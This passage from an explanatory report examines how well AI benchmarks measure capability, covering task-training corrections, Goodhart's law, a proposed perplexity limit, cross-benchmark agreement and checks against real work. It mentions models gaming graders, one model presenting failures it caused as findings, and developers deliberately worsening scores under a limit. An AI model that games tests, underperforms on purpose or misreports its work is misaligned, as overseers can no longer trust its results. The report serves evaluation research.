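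Rankings on both benchmarks changed significantly after the correction, and some families of models that had looked clearly superior no longer did. This result is more relevant here than the ImageNet result because it concerns language models and the kind of unequal training that developers actually use. Even with computing power held fixed, newer models still offered a modest improvement, so the result does not show that AI had stopped improving.

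Whether the corrected score is better is also debatable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept task training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. A school that wants help with mathematics homework should prefer the model that solves more problems as released, however it learned to do so. A researcher testing whether new methods produce models that learn better should prefer the corrected score. A forecaster may need both, since the gain from adding practice questions can't be repeated every year.

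The correction can be expensive, and suitable training data may not exist. If a developer trained a model on private tasks, an outsider will struggle to create comparable ones. The outsider also needs a way to train the model, which companies often don't offer for their best systems. The method is therefore easier to apply to models with downloadable weights than to the leading coding agents.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) later extended the idea to benchmarks of similar skills, which often rank the same models differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the rankings agree better when every model is first trained for each test, and they recommend making this training a default part of benchmarking.

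### Passing without doing the task

Testing models on fresh questions or giving them equal training doesn't reveal whether a model games the grader. New tasks that use the same grading method have the same weakness. A model that games the grader tries to get a passing grade instead of doing the task, which is different from giving an honest but incomplete answer that a weak test happens to accept. *BAITBENCH* studies this by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measuring whether agents take them.

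In practice, reviewers can check for training toward the test by reading a random sample of each model's accepted attempts. Suppose model A passes 70% of tasks and model B passes 75%, but reviewers find that 5% of A's accepted attempts and 20% of B's did not complete the task. The corrected pass rates are 66.5% and 60%, which puts A ahead. Reading only B's attempts because its score looked suspicious would have given a fair estimate of B's pass rate but not of the gap between the models.

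Koyejo thinks developers can tolerate a partly gamed signal in their own work. That seems right while gaming is rare. Tolerating it is riskier if the developer also uses the grader to train the model, because each round of training may then reward more gaming.

### Goodhart's law

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote the original version in 1975 about British monetary policy, saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which damage a benchmark to different degrees.

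The mildest kind is *regressional*. A measure equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest measurement also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is related to skill, but the tallest candidate is probably not the most skilful. The same thing happens when someone picks the model with the highest benchmark score. If models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, measurement error has one of 2, and both follow a bell curve, only 4²/(4² + 2²), or 80%, of a model's measured lead over the average is likely to be real. A model that scores 10 points above average probably has a true pass rate about 8 points above it. The top score is probably too high, but the model that earned it is still the best guess for first place.

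In the *extremal* variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. On SWE-bench Verified, a rise from 20% to 40% almost certainly meant better programming. Near the top of the scale, many of the remaining unsolved tasks were faulty, so a model could gain a point from memory or a lucky guess.

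The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that changes its connection to the goal. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, their marks on two tests may rise while the correlation between the tests falls. Task training can have the same effect. In the *adversarial* variant, other people respond to the measure with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A customer who buys whichever model scores highest gives developers a similar reason to produce high scores.

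El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure further is more likely to do harm when very large differences between the measure and the goal are relatively common. They call the law strong when pushing further does harm and weak when it is merely useless. The evidence from benchmarks fits this result. A leaderboard stays usable if every developer gets a small bonus from selection, but a model that games the grader on half the tasks can take first place without deserving it. Being a target is not enough to make a benchmark useless, since ImageNet was a target for years and its ranking of models held up.

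### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

In November 2026, the law became relevant to something with much higher stakes than a leaderboard when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

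Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pretraining loss is the loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

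Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied methods of modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Progress at prediction, measured by loss, should therefore reveal progress in AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that models got better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss fell. Measuring loss also doesn't require an answer key, which could contain errors. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code. Models are less likely to have memorised private text than a public benchmark.

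A limit on perplexity may also be better than a limit on computing power. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the amount used would not account for.

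Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with a capability index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number.

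| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT‑4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT‑4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

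Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could change the figure by altering how they train a model or format the test. He adds that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

Goodhart's law strengthens these objections, because a limit on how low perplexity can go would reverse developers' incentives. Companies have so far wanted low perplexity, and the main way to get it on unseen text is to predict the text better. Under a limit, they would want high perplexity in an otherwise capable model, and it is easy to make a score worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to words like "zero", so its perplexity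 on ordinary text would be very high. The past relationship between perplexity and capability comes from models whose developers had no reason to raise perplexity on purpose.

The capability index, Kaplan's alternative evidence, depends on benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning often consists of practice on tasks with checkable answers, so part of o3's 22-point lead over GPT‑4o may come from practice that doesn't help with other work. This matters less for a safety limit than for a measure of general ability, because a model that has practised breaking into computer networks is dangerous even if it does other things poorly. But a limit based on the index would give companies a reason to make their models score badly.

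The two sides disagree less than their argument over perplexity makes it seem. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he names several of the problems himself, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

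Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it. The second question may be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each compute loss on their own code, so their figures can't be compared directly. An outsider who saw a company's loss stop falling also couldn't tell whether its models had stopped improving or the company had changed the test.

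## Checking agreement between benchmarks

Comparing results across benchmarks adds a different kind of evidence from checking one benchmark at a time, because tests that different people built in different ways are unlikely to share the same mistakes. Suppose one group writes multiple-choice chemistry questions, and another asks models to plan laboratory procedures, which chemists grade. A wrong answer key in the first test can't affect the second, and a model that has memorised the first gets little help with the second. If both tests rank ten models in nearly the same order, the most likely explanation is a real difference between the models, such as how much chemistry they know.

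Tests built in the same way can agree for reasons other than capability. Two sets of multiple-choice questions may both favour models that have been trained on that format, as the newer models had been in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

A benchmark should also agree less with tests of other skills than with tests of the same skill, a property called discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. But if MATH scores agree just as closely with scores on a geography quiz, the MATH scores are evidence of something broader than mathematical skill.

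### What disagreement can mean

A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, near 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places by which a model's two ranks differ. If one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four models have moved by one place. Then Σ*d*² = 4 and *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, yet the two benchmarks disagree about which model is best.

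Low agreement between tests with the same label is a warning, but it doesn't show which test is at fault. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* grouped its 56 benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their creators meant different things by the same word. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports an example from around 20 models. After an adjustment for general capability, scores on AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for AI agents, correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests, but at only 0.13 with a test of misaligned behaviour. A company worried about misaligned behaviour would therefore learn little about it from AgentHarm.

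Sometimes there may be no stable trait to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports how often six models manipulated others in six simulated environments. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. A single "manipulation score" would be a poor proxy in that case, even if it came from a carefully built test.

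A less worrying cause of disagreement is a difference in difficulty. A hard test separates strong models and an easy one weak models, so they can disagree even if both measure mathematics. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, agreed only moderately with other mathematics benchmarks, and attributed this to its unusual difficulty. The correlations, measured here with Kendall's *τ*, were between 0.62 and 0.71. Without ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + *τ*)/2, so AIME and the other tests agreed on roughly 81% to 86% of pairs.

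*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on benchmarks of other capabilities, such as knowledge, as closely as they agreed with each other. Some benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same capability. High agreement between capability benchmarks is therefore good evidence that they measure the same thing, but weak evidence that it is the capability they are named after.

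### One factor behind twelve benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for all the correlations in a set of tests. With a single factor *F*, a model's score on benchmark *j*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*F* + *e*ⱼ.

The loading *λ*ⱼ is how strongly benchmark *j* reflects the factor, and *e*ⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark, including its errors. If the *e*ⱼ terms of two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. A much higher correlation would suggest that the two benchmarks share something else, which a second factor could represent.

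*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, and 421 of them had scores on enough benchmarks to include. The main results come from only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, and two tests in which an agent deals with a simulated user. Zhu calls these four the economic benchmarks. The other eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions.

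The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. The economic benchmarks agreed almost as closely with the academic ones as with each other. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (*R*² = 0.505). To remove this trend, Zhu fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below that line. The first factor's share then fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold. The plausible range for the change ran from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. When each model appeared only once, instead of once per effort setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Newer models clearly score higher on nearly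 every benchmark, but these data aren't enough to determine precisely how much of the shared factor is due to this trend.

### Two tests of the economic benchmarks

Zhu then asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score leaves out, and got opposite answers from two tests.

The structural test is whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after the date adjustment. A factor counts only if it accounts for more variation than the matching factor would in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. But that factor also had high loadings for a test of broad knowledge (0.69) and a set of hard coding tasks that Zhu had not classed as economic (0.82), so it isn't clearly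 about economic work.

The predictive test hides the scores on one economic benchmark and predicts them from the other eleven. One set of predictions used only a model's average score on those eleven, and the other used its scores on three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error, in units where each benchmark's variance is 1, was 0.037 lower with the factors, with a plausible range of 0.019 to 0.055. By this test, the factors held useful information that the average missed.

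The two answers are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to be distinguished from chance, but a much smaller pattern can measurably improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic work.

However, the predictive result came from linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using yes-or-no questions, using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear results are more credible because the tree methods fitted these data worse. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method in advance, and a small gain that reverses under another method is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct.

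Zhu recommends that anyone who introduces a benchmark run both tests. A benchmark that fails both probably measures the same general progress as the others. The tests compare benchmarks only with each other, so neither can show whether a high score predicts success in a real job.

### Explanations of the shared factor

The benchmarks may agree because models have a general capability, because developers improve every skill at once, or because all the scores rise over time. The last of these is the easiest to demonstrate. In a primary school, shoe size goes with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, suppose release date explains half of the variation in each of two benchmarks, so that each has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with date. Date alone would give the two benchmarks a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. If their measured correlation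 were 0.79, the correlation left after removing the date trend would be

(0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

Kearns found a similar pattern with model size, measured in parameters (a model's adjustable values). The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of size reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release date instead because developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models.

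Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, and proposes a model in which size influences several separate capabilities. In that model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominates. But Kearns also reports a version that rescales the scores in the same way and leaves size out, and its split is almost identical (41%, 37% and 14%). So the rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The proposed model predicted held-out tasks somewhat better on average than an earlier method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

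Later and larger models may score higher because they are more capable, in which case adjusting for date or size also removes real progress. These adjustments are still useful to someone choosing between models of the same age, because they show how much the benchmarks agree when neither model is newer.

Benchmarks may agree because models have a general capability or because developers work on many capabilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first explanation "deep" and the second "contingent", and points out that benchmark scores would look much the same under both, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

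After accounting for the main factor in benchmark scores, Epoch AI found a weaker one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. Relative to their general level, the Claude models were better at carrying out tasks as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that progress in one area doesn't automatically bring the same progress elsewhere, though the pattern was only borderline significant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found a comparable second factor in a larger collection of scores, and four of the five models at one end of it were Claude models.

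Some evidence supports the deep explanation too. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not named, although developers probably didn't train on that game. Both explanations are probably partly true. The difference matters when a developer changes its priorities. If the agreement depends on developers working on everything, a company that trains heavily for one benchmark can raise that score without improving much else. Correlations among past models would then be a poor guide to that company's next model.

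### Why agreement weakens at the frontier

A buyer usually chooses among a few leading models with similar abilities, but studies of agreement often include much weaker ones. Almost any two benchmarks will rank a 2026 model above a 2019 model, so including both models raises the correlation between the benchmarks without helping the buyer choose.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose scores on benchmarks *X* and *Y* both have a standard deviation of 1 across all models, and

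*Y* = *rX* + *e*,

where *r* is their correlation and *e* is scatter with a variance of 1 − *r*². Now keep only a group of models whose scores on *X* have a smaller standard deviation, *u*. The part of *Y* that depends on *X* shrinks to a variance of *r*²*u*², but the scatter stays the same. The correlation within the group is therefore

*r*′ = *ru*/√(*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²).

If the correlation is 0.9 across all models, then within a group of models with one fifth of the spread it is 0.18/√(0.0324 + 0.19), or about 0.38. If the scores follow bell curves, the correlation also determines how often the two benchmarks rank two models in the same order.

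| Spread of the group, compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| One half | 0.72 | 76% |
| One fifth | 0.38 | 62% |

Two benchmarks that agree closely overall may agree on which model is better in little more than six in ten pairs of leading models, compared with five in ten by chance. The formula behind this estimate assumes a linear relationship between the benchmarks' scores, with equal scatter throughout. Saturation can reduce agreement further.

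Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It also notes that such figures depend heavily on the range of models compared. For example, METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, covered models from 2019 to 2025. Fiction.liveBench covered only models released since December 2024, so it included far fewer pairs of models with a large gap in capability, which benchmarks can easily rank the same way.

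An evaluator should therefore calculate agreement among models similar to those being compared, and report how many models were used. Estimates from few models are imprecise. For example, a correlation of 0.38 among ten models is compatible with a true value from about −0.33 to 0.81, so disagreement among a few frontier models is weak evidence that either benchmark is bad. Agreement across all models is weak evidence that either benchmark can identify the best one, but it is more useful than agreement among similar models for judging the general direction of progress, because that means comparing generations that differ a great deal.

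### Benchmarks that mix several abilities

Correlations between total scores can hide differences within a benchmark. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, looks at individual questions instead. It extends the formula behind Fluid Benchmarking, which gives each model a single ability, by allowing several. With two abilities, a standard version of the formula for the chance of success is

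*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*))),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much the question depends on each, and *b* reflects its difficulty.

Ai2 fitted the method to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 did not give the program these labels. The program found two main dimensions that matched those groups, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. This shows that the method can recover a known division, but not that models have only two abilities, since Ai2 had chosen benchmarks of two broad kinds.

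One exception is BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Its scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. In one of its questions, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. It can therefore fail through poor reasoning as well as age bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reached the same conclusion about BBQ from rankings alone, and notes that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in companies' reports on new models. A better BBQ score in such a report may mostly reflect better reasoning.

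WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, combines harmful requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer. Ai2 found that results on the harmful requests mostly reflected safety, while results on the harmless ones were closer to general reasoning. If a benchmark had equal numbers of both, a model that handled 90% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones correctly would score 70%, and so would a model with the opposite results. Someone worried about dangerous answers should strongly prefer the first model, but would need to see the two scores separately to tell which it was.

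A benchmark that measures a mix of abilities can still be useful if the mix suits its purpose. For example, a customer who wants a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones may care about the combined score. But a rise in that score doesn't show which ability improved.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

If benchmarks share a few factors, some scores should be predictable without running the tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program first estimates a score from the model's typical performance and the benchmark's typical scores. It then adjusts the estimate using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, which capture patterns such as a model being better at coding than at mathematics.

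When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. They also found a set of five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, that the program could use to predict models' other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and comes from the same data that the researchers used to choose the five.

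The program was better at ordering models whose scores were far apart. It correctly ordered 83.8% of all pairs, 88.0% of pairs whose real scores differed by at least two points, and 92.1% of pairs that differed by at least five. About 77% of pairs differed by at least five points, so these figures imply that the program correctly ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs. That estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, but it suggests that the predictions were little better than guesses for models with similar scores.

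Developers can therefore predict some scores instead of running every benchmark on every early version of a model, but predictions can't show which finished model is better when the models perform similarly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predictable benchmark is still worth running, because the results can show where a model fails and whether it may have been trained on the test data.

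An evaluator can use the predictions to decide which scores to investigate. If a model's other results predict 60% on a coding benchmark but it scores 80%, the difference is several times the typical error. The model may have trained on the test, or it may be unusually good at that kind of coding. Testing it on new tasks would help show which explanation is right.

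## Checking scores against real work

Benchmarks can agree with each other and still fail to predict success in a job, because they may all leave out the same parts of the work. To check whether scores predict success, an evaluator needs to compare them with an outcome from outside the benchmark, such as whether a customer accepts the result. Psychologists call such an outcome a criterion. For example, when a university checks whether students with higher entrance exam marks get better degrees, the degree results are the criterion.

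### Comparing a score with an outcome

The evaluator chooses an outcome that matters for the decision, measures it for several models that also have benchmark scores, and compares the two. Suppose a software company gives several models the same 100 repair jobs, and its programmers accept a share *c* of each model's repairs. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, then

*c* = *a* + *bs* + *e*,

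where *s* is the benchmark score, *a* and *b* are constants, and *e* is scatter that differs from model to model.

The score ranks the models correctly if *b* is positive and the scatter is small compared with the differences between models. It gives the level directly only if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so that a score of 70% means 70 accepted repairs. Otherwise, the company has to convert the score first. The score shows the pace of progress only if *b* stays the same from one generation of models to the next. While *b* is 0.5, a 10-point gain in the score means five more accepted repairs.

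Studies that compare benchmark scores with results on real work are rare because real tasks take a long time and people usually have to grade the results by hand. Most therefore cover only a few models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between score and outcome could be due to chance.

People also disagree about what counts as good work, which makes a benchmark look like a worse predictor than it is. The measured correlation is roughly

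measured *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome),

where a reliability of 1 means that repeated measurements always agree. If the true correlation is 0.9, the score's reliability is 0.95 and the graders' is 0.5, the measured correlation will be only about 0.62.

The criterion is usually a proxy too. A programmer who accepts a fix has judged that the code looks right, but the code may still cause problems a year later. If a score and a criterion disagree, the criterion may be wrong.

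### Software that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

The most detailed check of this kind on a coding benchmark is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers merge if they accept it. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

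The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR also reports that the gap without the adjustment was 34.9 points. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the average acceptance rate before adjustment, then

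*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *A* ≈ 58% and *M* ≈ 23%, or about 33% after adjustment. Someone who took the test score as the share of faults the models had repaired acceptably would have expected about 1.7 times too many good repairs.

This result about the level is strong. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That range would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

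METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more overly strict tests, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Finding one such task in 27 is compatible with a true share of such tasks as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose those patches at random.

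The evidence on the trend is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could plausibly be from −1 to 20 points a year. When METR counted only models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

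The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches show what the tests missed. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but acceptance hardly improved, because many of the new passes were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code was better. The test score therefore exaggerated the first improvement and understated the second. It also didn't reflect a difference in code quality between developers. GPT‑5 had 61 passing patches, about as many as the two newest Claude models, but its code was substantially worse.

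These models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study measures how useful the models' first attempts were.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Another approach is to give models an organisation's own work and have its staff judge the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly testing how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

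Epoch AI expanded the idea in October. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

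In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded models' work against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But a task that scores 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and fix the remaining problems. In one pilot experiment, GPT‑6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' replies that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

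A second round in November used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT‑6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index.

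That 17-point gap could be luck if the difference between the two models varies enough from task to task. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks. If the difference had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 15/√11, or about 4.5 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were more than about 25 points, luck would be a reasonable explanation.

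The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. If Epoch AI counted only tasks that met the full standard, both models would score 0%. That tie is the relevant result for a manager who wants to hand over a task completely, but the 17-point difference could mean many fewer corrections for one who plans to correct the model's work.

Even a score of zero leaves the model's true success rate uncertain. A model that could do 24% of such tasks would still fail all 11 about one time in twenty. The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but the remaining tasks underestimate the share of Epoch AI's work that models can do. If Epoch AI keeps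 removing tasks that models have mastered, the score could stay low while more of the work is automated.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean the index is wrong, because it combines many abilities and a particular job needs only some of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the previous pair of models. GPT‑6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but was 3 points behind on software engineering.

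Another test based on professional work puts the newer pair in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT‑6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they call it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be correct for the tasks tested, but neither can show which model is better at real work in general. A buyer should give more weight to the test that is closer to the work they need done.

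### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some benchmarks come closer to a criterion by using the kind of work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval consists of assignments from many occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes several of these assignments. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a price quote for a potential client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. In another, it turns two field investigators' reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

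GDPval covers a much wider range of work than a coding benchmark, and industry experts judge the results. Its main limitation is that each assignment is self-contained. The model gets a clear request and the necessary documents, and usually returns a single file. In a real job, an employee may first have to work out what the client wants, find the right spreadsheet, or ask a colleague why two prices differ.

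Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, argues on an Epoch AI podcast that a very high GDPval score should be evidence only that AI can do self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work. He cites Florian Brand, who reviewed GDPval for Epoch AI and compared its tasks to fixing individual bugs. AI has greatly changed how programmers work without replacing the whole profession, and it could do the same for other office workers. This fits Epoch AI's polling, in which people who used AI for work mostly used it for only part of a task.

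GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues object to this, arguing that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few areas, so their own benchmark leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Their choice makes sense for tracking what the most advanced models can do in the areas that matter most, but someone who wants to know how AI might affect ordinary office jobs needs the fields they left out.

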